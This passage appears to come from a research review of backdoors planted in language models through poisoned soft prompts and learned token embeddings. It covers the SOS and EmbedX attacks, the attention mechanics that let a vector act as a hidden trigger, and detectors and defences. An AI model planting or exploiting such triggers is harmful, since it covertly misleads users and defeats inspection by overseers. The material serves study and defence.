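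The backdoor explains little of that difference. Yao and colleagues report that adding it lowered accuracy by less than 10% in every case, although text prompts lost more than soft prompts. Most of the 44-point gap on MNLI must therefore have existed before the attack, when the four tokens AutoPrompt found were already a poor prompt for that task.

The text prompts were also shorter, at 4 tokens against 10 to 32 vectors for the soft prompts, but the theoretical advantage of vectors over tokens applies to prompts of equal length. Du and colleagues' one-vector prompts suggest that a high success rate doesn't require a long prompt, though a longer one may well improve clean accuracy. A separately optimised trigger may also have compensated for a weak text prompt and narrowed the gap in success rates.

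P-Tuning v2 has the further advantage of acting at every layer, but Prompt Tuning, which adds vectors only at the input, also did well. On BERT-large, its success rate was at least 97.2% and its clean accuracy was 77.0% to 92.2%. Optimised text on RoBERTa-large had a success rate of at least 90.8% and clean accuracy of 42.8% to 82.5%. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

### Models without instruction tuning

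None of the models in these three studies had been instruction-tuned, so a trained backdoor does not need a model that can follow instructions. A backdoor can be trained whenever the vectors can influence the output and gradient descent can find values with the right effect.

A written rule would probably have failed on most of these models, but none of the three teams tried one, so their results can't show that a soft prompt is more reliable than a written rule on a model that follows instructions well. Such a model already follows written rules almost every time on easy tasks, so a soft prompt may add little there. The three studies also tested only classification, where the attacker needs to change a single word of output. Making a chat model write something it was trained to avoid could be much harder.

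Evidence from harmless tasks suggests that soft prompts can outperform written instructions on an instruction-tuned model. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hundreds of language tasks. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7, while the tasks' own written instructions scored about 0.2 on the tasks where the researchers tested them. Some of this gap probably reflects answer format, which the soft prompts learned from 450 examples per task and the written instructions may not have specified.

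### What a recipient can check

High accuracy on clean data is little evidence that a downloaded soft prompt is safe, because poisoned prompts usually score about as well as clean ones. Ordinary test data is also unlikely to contain a rare trigger word. The sentence-by-sentence checks that catch written rules do not work on a soft prompt.

Interpreting a soft prompt by its nearest vocabulary words, as Lester and colleagues did, can be badly misleading. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for GPT-2 with another two-part loss. One part rewarded accuracy on a classification task, and the other kept the vectors close to the embeddings of a chosen text. They used 62 irrelevant texts, including instructions for different tasks. On four of the five datasets, the nearest words matched the chosen text with an average overlap of at least 94%, while accuracy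 fell by 2% or less.

This works because each word is the nearest neighbour of every point in a region of the embedding space, so a vector can move within that region and change the model's behaviour while its nearest word stays the same. Accuracy fell by 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 model and only 0.2% on the largest. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a supplier could use harmless nearest words to hide a prompt that, for example, ranks job applicants unfairly. The nearest words also omit what makes a soft prompt work. Replacing the vectors with them removes all of the improvement in performance, according to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025).

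A better approach is to have the model describe the prompt. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) run the soft prompt through the model and save the activations. They then run the model on a list of descriptions of other tasks that ends with placeholders, and insert the saved activations at the placeholders. The model often continues with a description of the soft prompt's task. On two Llama chat models, the descriptions were more accurate for soft prompts that performed better.

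Ramati and colleagues also used the method to find unwanted shortcuts. In a dataset of sentence pairs, certain words happen to occur more often with certain labels, and a model can learn to rely on them. When the researchers asked which features each prompt used, the answers often contained these words, and the prompts with such answers tended to give biased predictions. Such a shortcut resembles a backdoor, since a word pushes the model towards a label. But the researchers already knew which words to look for, and the words were common in the training data, unlike a rare trigger.

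Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama to translate soft prompts into text. When used as prompts, the translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for Ramati and colleagues' method. However, the translator's training data describes each task but not how the soft prompt solves it. A poisoned prompt for film reviews might therefore be translated as an instruction to label reviews positive or negative, which is accurate but doesn't reveal the trigger. Neither team's main experiments included a backdoored prompt.

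A recipient can also search for the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes a method for text classifiers in which a program takes each possible target label and looks for a string that, when added to clean inputs from other classes, makes the model give that label. If the program finds one easily, the model may have a backdoor. In principle, a recipient could run the same search on a frozen model with the soft prompt loaded.

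*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors in trained prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A small trained network produces prompt vectors for each image, while the rest of the model stays frozen. For each class, the program searches for a barely visible pixel change that makes the model assign unrelated images to that class. It reports a backdoor if the search succeeds much more easily for one class than for the others.

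The program judged 47 of 50 models correctly, wrongly flagging one of the 10 clean models and missing two of the 40 backdoored ones. It took less than an hour to check 50 classes, and it still detected backdoors that the researchers had trained to evade it. Further training with the reconstructed triggers and correct labels cut the average attack success rate from 84.37% to 6.10%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Jindal and colleagues have not tested triggers based on an image's meaning, such as a type of object.

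*LMSanitator* (2023) points out that searching for a trigger is harder in text because tokens are discrete. Its method protects users of prompt tuning, but it looks for backdoors in the pretrained model, not the soft prompt. A program can search among embeddings instead, but it may find vectors that match no word. It may also raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues showed that a freely chosen vector can force an unwanted answer from a model with no backdoor, and Jindal and colleagues mention a similar problem with older image methods, which sometimes find noise that fools a clean model.

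Other detectors examine trained parameters without running the model. Most of this work concerns adapters, small sets of weights that users add to a model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarised each adapter with 20 statistics and trained a classifier on them. The classifier correctly labelled every test adapter as backdoored or clean for three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. *PEFTGuard* (2024) and *Z-PEFT* (2026) also examine adapters' parameters, and *Z-PEFT* is designed to catch kinds of attack absent from its training data.

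The 20 statistics describe changes to a model's weight matrices, so they don't apply to a soft prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. A similar detector for soft prompts would need many clean and poisoned examples for each base model, because a soft prompt trained for one model normally doesn't work on another. Collecting them looks feasible, since Kongsomjit and colleagues trained thousands of soft prompts for their translators. Until such a detector exists, a recipient who has the model's weights and enough trustworthy labelled data can avoid the risk by training a new prompt.

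## How a learned vector carries a condition, and its limits

A poisoned soft prompt depends on the frozen model to combine its fixed vectors with the text. All the language models discussed so far are transformers, where one position in the sequence can affect another only through attention.

### One learned vector in one attention head

Each layer of a transformer has one or more attention heads, followed by a small network that processes every position separately. For each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores each position it can use by comparing that position's key with the query at the current position. It then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values.

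Suppose the user's text has n tokens, with scores s₁ … sₙ and values c₁ … cₙ. Without a prompt, the output is

t = A₁c₁ + … + Aₙcₙ, where Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Z and Z = exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)

Now place one learned vector in front of the text, with score s₀ and value v. Its share of the attention is

a = exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + Z)

The share of content token j falls to exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₀) + Z), which equals (1 − a) × Aⱼ. The output therefore becomes

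output = (1 − a) × t + a × v

This derivation comes from *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023). The learned vector and v are the same for every input, but the vector's share a depends on how well its key matches the current query, which can depend on the text. Training can therefore adjust the vector so that its key matches well only when the query contains signs of the trigger, and so that v pushes the output towards the attacker's answer.

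Suppose, using invented numbers, that a head processes a negative review of ten tokens, each with a score of 1, so Z is about 27.2. The learned vector scores 0 without the trigger and 6 with it. Its share a is then 1/28.2, or about 0.04, without the trigger and 403.4/430.6, or about 0.94, with it. Suppose also that the label is "positive" when a single number in the output is above zero, and that the review contributes −1 to this number and the learned vector +2, weighted by their shares. The output is −0.89 without the trigger and +1.81 with it, so the trigger flips the label.

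The same vector has less effect on a longer text, because more tokens compete for attention:

| Content tokens | a without trigger | a with trigger | Output without trigger | Output with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.94 | −0.89 | +1.81 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.60 | −0.99 | +0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.13 | −1.00 | −0.61 |

At 1,000 tokens the backdoor fails. But shares grow exponentially with scores, so raising the triggered score from 6 to about 7.3 would make it work again. Training on long texts might raise the score that much.

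In *Prefix-Tuning+*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor results of learned prefixes on recent models to this competition between prefix and input. A short prefix has little influence on a long input, while a long prefix can leave the input with too little influence. When they trained on few examples, LLaMA2-7B-Chat classified 61.3% of the DBPedia texts correctly with a learned prefix and 90.1% with LoRA, a common kind of adapter. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 82.0% and 89.5%. In earlier tests by Li and Liang, longer prefixes improved performance up to about 200 positions for summarising and 10 for describing tables, then performance dropped slightly.

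### How the trigger reaches the query

The example assumes that the trigger changes the query, but a head computes each query from a single position. In the first layer, that position contains only information about its own token and its place in the sequence. A model that labels a review after reading it computes the label at the last position, where the first-layer query is the same regardless of the review's content. An earlier layer must therefore copy information about the trigger to the last position before a later layer's query there can match the learned vector.

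The process can also start at the trigger word, whose query can match the learned vector in the first layer. This changes the output at the trigger word's position, and later layers can carry the change to the last position. Either way, the model needs at least two layers of attention.

In models that process text from left to right, such as LLaMA, each position can use only earlier positions. A soft prompt at the front is therefore unaffected by the text after it, and its keys and values in every layer are the same for any text, even though the attacker trained only the input vectors. BERT and RoBERTa process text in both directions, so beyond the first layer the prompt's positions can take in information about the trigger.

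None of the three studies of poisoned prompts in the previous section measured attention, so it is unclear whether real backdoors work like the example. Petrov and colleagues found that the attention on each position of prefixes trained for ordinary tasks stayed nearly constant across inputs, which suggests a different mechanism. Those prefixes had no trigger to respond to, so poisoned ones may behave differently. But even a constant push from the prefix can affect inputs differently, because the small networks between attention layers are nonlinear. The push might change the label only when it combines with the signal from the trigger word.

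Researchers have traced a trigger's path in more detail in models with backdoors in their weights. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the Gaperon models, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers ran each model with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They used the same method to find the heads that normally encode a text's language.

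They then compared the ten most important heads for each purpose. Across three model sizes, the two lists shared three to six heads. This gives a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads on the two lists, of 0.18 to 0.43. Random lists would score below 0.01. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the heads shared for French were much later, in layers 27 and 30. This is consistent with early layers recognising the trigger and later ones acting on it.

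Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

In the Gaperon study, pretraining largely reused existing circuitry for the trigger, though it could have built separate circuitry. A soft prompt doesn't change the weights, so it has to work through existing attention heads. The comparison is indirect because the study covers one harmless behaviour and no soft prompts.

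### What a prefix cannot change

The formula also implies that a prefix cannot change the ratio of attention between two content tokens within the same layer, because the prefix multiplies every content token's share by the same factor, 1 − a. If a head gives one word 0.6 of its attention and another 0.3, a learned vector that takes half of the total leaves them with 0.3 and 0.15, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second.

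To test the consequences, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly for 91% of sequences. When they retrained all its weights to sort in descending order, it was correct for 85%, but when they trained only a prefix for the same task, it was correct for 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

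A prefix worked much better when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained another small model to sort in ascending order, sort in descending order, add one or add two, without indicating which task to perform. Without a prefix, the model did each task about a quarter of the time. With a prefix of one vector, it did the chosen task between 90% and 98% of the time.

In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, a prefix also produced a new combination, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on counting how often each number occurred, which none of the training tasks had required. In a four-layer model, LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix reached 92% on the counting task, so a shortage of parameters alone does not explain the prefix's failure.

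Researchers disagree about how far this limit extends to large models. *Prefix-Tuning+* reports that a learned prefix changed attention patterns in LLaMA2-7B-Chat considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This is consistent with the formula, which applies to one layer with given inputs. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can change attention in the next layer by changing that layer's inputs. They add that full retraining can make changes that a prefix cannot, and that their experiments used toy problems.

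The limit probably matters little for most trigger rules. A language model can already recognise a word and give a familiar label, so the prompt only has to connect the two. It might not be able to implement a condition that requires an unfamiliar kind of counting. The limit also applies to text prompts, whose tokens enter attention in the same way, so it can't explain why vectors would work better than words.

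### What coin flips show about prompts

Researchers usually can't prove that a text prompt is the best of its length, because there are too many to try. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, avoided this problem by using a vocabulary of two tokens, heads and tails. This vocabulary allows only 64 text prompts of six tokens, and they tried them all.

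Small networks were first trained to predict the next flip in sequences from coins whose bias was random. The ideal predictor for this task gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips.

The new task was to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Under the rule, a text prompt of six flips gives a prediction of 12.5% if it has no heads and 25% if it has one, so no prompt of that length gives 20%. The prediction also changes with each new flip. After one head in six flips, another head raises it from 25% to 33%, although it should stay at 20%.

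A soft prompt of six vectors made both a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, predict this coin optimally, which no sequence of six flips did. The researchers trained the prompt on sequences of 50 flips, and it remained nearly optimal on sequences of up to 200. The vectors evidently put the networks into a state of confidence that six real flips could not produce.

In one task, the coin was equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 80% of the time. A soft prompt improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Retraining the weights did make them optimal, as did LoRA on the transformer. Optimal prediction here requires a probability distribution over the coin's chance of heads with peaks at 20% and 80% and nothing in between. The original training had produced networks that predict from a distribution with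 a single peak, and real flips can only sharpen that peak.

The two-coin task resembles a backdoor, since the network has to behave in one of two ways depending on the input. The task was hard because the networks had never learned to keep two separate possibilities open. Language models are trained on many texts in which one word changes what should follow, so the failure does not mean they would struggle with a simple trigger. Genewein and colleagues expect trained soft prompts to work better than text prompts in large models too, given enough training examples, though their transformer had only one attention layer.

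### A theorem about text prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit for text prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They consider a transformer with fixed weights and one text prompt that must serve every query in a finite set. The prompt solves the task if the average of −log Pr(correct answer) is at most a chosen value α.

Their theorem states that for some sets of queries and some α, no transformer can solve the task for every possible set of answers with a prompt of at most c × Lᵈ tokens, where L is the length of the longest answer and c and d are constants, with d greater than 1. The answers can be any length. The proof constructs two queries for which any transformer's outputs become more alike as the prompt grows, so it eventually cannot answer both correctly.

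This does not rule out trigger rules written in words. The answers in the classification experiments are labels of a few tokens. For answers of limited length and queries known in advance, Yu and colleagues prove that it is possible to build a transformer that has a suitable text prompt for every set of answers. The result concerns specially built models, so it does not guarantee that such a prompt exists for LLaMA or GPT-4.

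The theorem is also not a direct comparison with soft prompts. The paper cites earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset, but notes that those proofs use quite different settings, such as specially constructed transformers.

Another result resembles the dilution in the attention formula, except that here the prompt dilutes the content. If the prompt is far longer than the answer, and the answer is longer than the query, the model gives nearly the same answers to any two queries with the same length and last token. With such a prompt, the model would also miss a trigger anywhere in the query except the last token.

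Yu and colleagues also show that deciding whether any text prompt within a length limit reaches a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and automated searches such as *PARASITE* often find useful prompts anyway.

### Can anyone read a soft prompt?

Researchers disagree about whether a soft prompt can be put into words, which matters for detecting a hidden condition. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They argue that directly comparing the two can therefore mislead, and that attackers could use unreadable prompts to manipulate deployed models.

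*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* gives two possible reasons why soft prompts are hard to read as words. Token embeddings are sparse in a very large space, so the nearest word may be far from the learned vector. Models are also trained only on real tokens, so they may behave erratically on vectors that lie between token embeddings. The paper requires a readable prompt to have text that reflects what the vectors do and that people can understand.

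Making prompts both effective and readable was difficult. On yes-or-no questions, the best soft prompt raised a small T5 model's accuracy from 38% to 62%, but a method that kept the prompt tied to real tokens left it at 38%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to search for text prompts for sentiment classification. Adding a reward for natural-sounding text lowered accuracy with five-token prompts from 81% to 71%, and the prompts were still disconnected words. These were old, small models, and the second test did not use soft prompts, so it shows only that rewarding readability reduced accuracy in that search.

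More recent work gets readable text by running the soft prompt through a model. Kongsomjit and colleagues tested their trained translator on held-out classification tasks, where its descriptions contained 80% of the correct labels on average. An earlier method from Ramati and colleagues recovered none of the labels. That method needs no training, but it depends heavily on which layers the researcher picks.

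In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had a model describe its own soft prompt. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers, which did not mention the animal. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors to make the same model reproduce those sequences without the instruction. They put the soft prompt in place of the system prompt and asked the model to repeat its system prompt. A search built the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predicted the numbers.

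The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. With these texts as system prompts, the model gave that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 5% under its default prompt. Seven methods that searched for text without a soft prompt were each run 20 times, and none of them ever named the animal.

The descriptions are not fully reliable. The description of one prompt, recovered from data chosen to make a model flatter its users, included an unrelated remark about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues warn that descriptions can contain invented material, and that a single prompt may capture only the most obvious effect of a dataset. Their test was also unusually favourable, because a written instruction had produced the data and so there was a sentence to recover. An ordinary soft prompt may have no equivalent in words.

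*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) gives evidence that some of a soft prompt's content is lost when it is put into words. The researchers trained soft prompts of one to three vectors to help a vision-language model find objects in images. Asking the model directly about the vectors failed because it usually took them for blank spaces, the tokens their training had started from. So the researchers had the model describe the objects while the soft prompt was active, and turned those descriptions into a written prompt.

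On a 0-to-100 scale of detection quality, the written prompts averaged 12.5 and the best soft prompts 14.7. The same procedure without a soft prompt scored 12.2, so most of the benefit came from describing the images. When the researchers moved the prompts to a newer model, the original soft prompts did better than their written descriptions on 18 of 20 datasets.

The paper also reports a small arithmetic test in which the model could not describe a soft prompt on its own, but often described it exactly when the question preserved the context in which the prompt was trained. For a poisoned prompt, that context might have to include the trigger, which an inspector does not know. A model's description can reveal a soft prompt's main purpose, but none of these studies tested whether it would include a rare trigger.

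### Three explanations for the advantage

Soft prompts could work better than written rules because vectors offer a larger space of inputs than text, because training adjusts them directly for the desired output, or because the model doesn't need to interpret and follow a stated rule. More than one of these explanations may be true, and testing each requires a different comparison.

To test whether the larger space matters, Genewein and colleagues compared soft prompts with the best text of the same length, using the same loss, and the soft prompts did better. Petrov and colleagues show how large the theoretical difference can be. If a user sends one token from a vocabulary of ten and the model replies with one, there are 10¹⁰ possible rules that assign a reply to each token. A one-token text prompt can select at most ten of these rules. In a transformer built for the purpose, a single vector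 can select any of them, because it stores the reply to each token as a separate number. A trigger rule is one of these rules, with the attacker's reply assigned to one token. Real models do not decode vectors this way, but the larger space has some effect on them too. LLaMA-7B produced 24,426 different continuations from its 32,000 possible one-token prompts, while an incomplete search over single vectors found 46,812.

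A larger space can help because it contains better prompts or because it is easier to search. The animal experiment by Hu and colleagues illustrates the second possibility. The original instruction to love the animal predicted the numbers best, with a loss of 0.410, so good text existed. Using a soft prompt helped the researchers find text with a loss of 0.437, compared with 0.452 for the best direct text search.

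Researchers could measure the effect of training on the desired output by comparing a plain written rule with optimised text for the same trigger and model. If optimised text closed most of the gap between written rules and soft prompts, vectors would not be essential for reliable triggering. *PoisonPrompt* reports high success rates for optimised text, which suggests that vectors may not be essential, but it did not test a written rule.

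The clearest evidence that a prompt can work without the model understanding it comes from untrained networks. Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for a transformer whose weights were random and stayed frozen. With these prompts, the transformer predicted flips of coins with unknown bias almost optimally for the first 50 flips, the length used to train the prompts, but its predictions quickly worsened after that. No other kind of prompt worked. A random network understands nothing, so the vectors must have exploited the way it happened to process numbers.

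One could test whether this matters for language models by comparing a written rule with a soft prompt on the same model, before and after instruction tuning. If written rules are less reliable because models understand them poorly, instruction tuning should help the written rule much more than the soft prompt, and the gap between them should shrink as models get better at following instructions. None of the studies described so far made this comparison.

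A chat model may recognise an instruction and still refuse to follow it. A soft prompt might avoid the refusal, but only if the frozen model can still produce the behaviour. Petrov and colleagues argue that prompts can bring out existing skills but may be unable to create new harmful ones. Because attacks on chat models succeed, they conclude that current safety training hides unwanted skills without removing them.

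## A learned vector stored as a word in a chat model

A poisoned soft prompt relies on the model to distinguish triggered text from ordinary text. In the SOS attack, Yang and colleagues stored a learned vector as a token's embedding, so the embedding lookup makes that distinction instead.

The attacker in their scenario publishes an altered copy of an open model. Unofficial copies are popular because some run on cheaper hardware and others let users skip the wait for the developer's permission. In March 2024, the official Llama 2 chat model had about 1.4 million downloads, and one user's compressed copy had about 248,000.

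### How the vector gets into the model

Yang and colleagues froze the chat model, placed a vector v after the embeddings of each training input and used gradient descent to lower

L(v) = Σ −log Pr(y | [E(x); v])

where y is the answer they wanted for the input x. They then overwrote one row of the embedding table with v.

The loss for a poisoned soft prompt has a second term that preserves the answers to clean inputs. SOS needs neither that term nor any clean examples, because clean inputs don't contain v. Unlike a soft prompt at the front of the input in a left-to-right model, v comes after the text and can take in information from it through attention.

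### Why ordinary answers stay the same

Text without the chosen token produces the same vectors as before, so the model's answers don't change. Yang and colleagues confirmed this on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, where the original and altered models had identical scores. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes training new words for harmless purposes, with the same guarantee for text that doesn't use them.

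The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary text that happens to contain the token. It also requires separate tables for reading and writing tokens, which the four models in the SOS experiments have. Google's Gemma models use one table for both, so changing a token's row also changes how likely the model is to write that token, which slightly shifts the probability of every other token.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, stored vectors in the same way in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Without the trigger, the modified models' accuracy on mathematics questions differed from the original models' by up to 10 points. But each test had only 43 or 50 questions, and both versions should have made the same calculations, so the differences probably come from randomness in how the models pick tokens.

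### A fixed sentence and a change of style

In their simplest test, Yang and colleagues trained the vector on ten inputs, all paired with the same target sentence. They tried three target sentences, two false claims and a threat. They then added the trigger to 1,000 new inputs from each of two datasets, one of instructions and one of questions.

They compared the outputs with the target using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. A perfect copy scores 1, and a ten-word sentence with one wrong word scores 0.9. Average scores ranged from 0.961 to 1.000, and exact matches ranged from 907 to 1,000 out of 1,000. Because the target never changes, this test measures whether the vector can make the model ignore the request altogether.

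The style test is harder because the answer has to change with the question. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite ten answers to sound like a storybook pirate, then trained the vector to make the chat model produce those rewrites. Another version of GPT-3.5 rated the style of new answers from 0 to 10, and a rating of 7 or higher counted as a success.

| Model | Fixed sentence (ROUGE-L) | Style, instructions | Style, questions |
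|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.998–1.000 | 98/100 | 97/100 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.961–1.000 | 99/100 | 95/100 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.971–1.000 | 98/100 | 99/100 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.978–1.000 | 84/100 | 93/100 |

The rating covers only style, so a wrong or irrelevant answer still counts as a success if it sounds like a pirate. On Vicuna-7B, one training example was enough to give 91 successes out of 100. Vectors trained on either dataset also worked on the other, with 92 successes in one direction and 79 in the reverse.

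Yang and colleagues also tried to make Vicuna-7B work a false claim about an election into otherwise normal answers. They checked the answers by hand and give no success rate, only saying that some were less successful than others. Mixing a falsehood into a sensible answer seems harder than repeating a sentence or adopting an accent.

### What the success rates measure

Because the vector is the trigger, these success rates measure how strongly it can steer a chat model, not how well it can encode a rule. When Yang and colleagues moved v to a different token, and then to a new one they had added to the vocabulary, the results were identical. The token's spelling makes no difference because the later layers receive only v.

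A fair comparison would test learned vectors against a direct written instruction that program code inserts, as in the chat templates of Fogel and colleagues. Yang and colleagues did not make that comparison, but in another of their experiments, learned vectors beat optimised text on all four models.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a vector against a written instruction in the reasoning models. They trained the vector to make words of hesitation, such as "wait", more likely after each reasoning step. With the vector present, all four models kept reasoning until they reached the 4,000-token limit on every question, compared with 0% to 14% of questions without it. The rate stayed at 100% when the researchers added a general instruction to be concise, but they did not test a written instruction to reason without end.

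### A learned word against a written description

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) come closer to a fair comparison. They added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, and trained only the vectors for those words. Each word stood for a kind of answer, such as a short, flattering or incorrect one, and appeared in a sentence asking for that kind of answer.

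The researchers measured how far each word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. Across seven behaviours, the learned words closed 92% of the gap between the two on average. The researchers also asked the model what the words meant and used its descriptions as instructions, and these closed 83%.

That advantage comes entirely from one behaviour, using the word "like" more often, for which the learned word closed 103% of the gap and the description closed 32%. On the other six behaviours, the descriptions did slightly better on average, at about 92% compared with 90% for the learned words. A person might also have written clearer instructions than the model's own descriptions.

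On five more complex behaviours, such as bringing islands into every answer, the learned words scored 1.54 to 1.91 out of 2, while the written prompts used to generate the training examples scored 1.72 to 1.92. A learned vector seems to have little advantage over a clear sentence when the behaviour is easy to describe and the model follows instructions reasonably well.

Single words were much poorer substitutes. The first synonym Gemma gave for each learned word closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best synonym closed 39%. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replaced their vector with the nearest real token, the attack stopped working. They then added noise during training so that the attack would still work after small changes to the vector. Training succeeded even with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the embedding values, but the attack still failed with the nearest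 token, which was evidently too far from the learned vector.

A learned vector also rarely works in another model. When Yang and colleagues moved the fixed-sentence vector from Vicuna-7B to Llama 2, it produced the exact sentence in none of 1,000 cases, and the style vector worked in 7 of 100. A fixed-sentence vector trained on both models gave 995 exact matches on Vicuna-7B but only six on Llama 2. Real words can work across models more easily. One of the odder synonyms Gemma gave for its single-sentence word was "lack", and Hewitt and colleagues found that asking for a "lack answer" produced shorter answers from both Gemma and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

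### Marking text that a model should ignore

Yang and colleagues also propose a harmless use for stored vectors. A developer could publish a "copyright token", and website owners could place it around their text to stop the model from using that text in its answers. The token would not affect text the model had already learned during training.

The researchers wrote 20 questions, each with two passages that supported different answers. They trained the vector on ten questions and tested it on the other ten, protecting each passage in turn, which gave 20 cases per model. Depending on the model, the response gave the answer from the unprotected passage in 15 to 20 cases and used the protected passage in 0 to 5. Mistral made no errors. Llama 2 always gave the answer from the unprotected passage but also included the protected one in five cases.

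Of the SOS experiments, this one comes closest to a rule. The lookup still detects the token, but the model must then identify the text between the two markers and treat it differently. Using only an end marker was less reliable. The test was very small, and anyone collecting text for a model could delete the markers.

Yang and colleagues suggest fingerprinting models as another use, though they did not test it. A developer would store a token that produces a secret sentence, then type that token into a suspected copy of the model to see whether the sentence appears. The test would fail if a thief had restored the token's original embedding.

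### Training the model as well

In *EmbedX*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted several words to activate the same backdoor, so that it would work for speakers of different dialects or languages. They first learned a vector for a frozen model, keeping the vector close to ordinary embeddings. They then trained the model itself on clean and triggered examples, with penalties that made its internal signals similar for both. Finally, they moved the embeddings of chosen words towards the vector.

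On four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on every triggered input in four classification datasets. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger was 89.2% to 98.0%. Adding another trigger word took less than a second, compared with minutes of retraining for two older methods.

EmbedX is weaker evidence than SOS of what a vector can do alone, because it also trains the weights to produce the behaviour. The vector still matters, since when Yan and colleagues used a random one instead, success on a task with six emotions fell from 100% to 18.5% for BLOOM-7B and 32.5% for LLaMA2-7B. On two-class tasks, the random vector usually succeeded, but clean accuracy fell as low as 11.5%. This drop in clean accuracy is hard to explain, because clean inputs don't contain the vector.

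*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) later tested EmbedX on the subtler goal of making Llama-2-7B-chat speak negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. GPT-5 nano rated the answers from 0 (no negativity) to 1. EmbedX raised the average only from 0.13 to about 0.22, while a backdoor triggered by the topic itself reached 0.37 to 0.48, depending on how the researchers prepared the training answers.

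The difference may come more from the training data than from the trigger. GPT-4 wrote the training answers for the stronger topic backdoor, while Llama wrote those for EmbedX. Ordinary fine-tuning on Llama's answers, also with a topic trigger, averaged 0.21. Still, a backdoor with a perfect success rate on short labels evidently doesn't necessarily change the tone of longer answers to the same degree.

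Das and colleagues also tried two defences. CROW retrains the model so that its internal signals change more smoothly between layers. It lowered EmbedX's average to 0.19, but it also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from about 0.44 to 0.38. CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a trusted model and replaces suspicious tokens. It brought negativity back to 0.13 and left the knowledge score at 0.45, but it needs memory for two models.

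According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the BEEAR defence searches for a change to the embeddings that brings out harmful behaviour, then trains the model to answer safely despite that change. When EmbedX's target was a fixed sentence, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time against BEEAR. Without the penalties EmbedX uses to disguise triggered inputs, the rate was 44.5%.

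### Finding an altered embedding

Filters that examine the text can find a trigger only if it looks out of place. Yang and colleagues tested ONION, which removes words that make a text less predictable. ONION removed 99% of the triggers when the token was unusual, but as few as 3% when it was an everyday expression. Since an attacker can assign the vector to any token, such a filter offers little protection.

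Checking the embedding table makes more sense. Yang and colleagues advise users to verify a model's source, but the design of SOS allows a more precise test, which they did not try. A user who has the official release can compare its embedding table with the copy's, row by row. If the copy is otherwise unaltered, only the row that contains v will differ, and its position reveals the trigger token. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, so the test compares about 131 million pairs of numbers, which an ordinary computer can do easily. Copying the official row back removes the backdoor.

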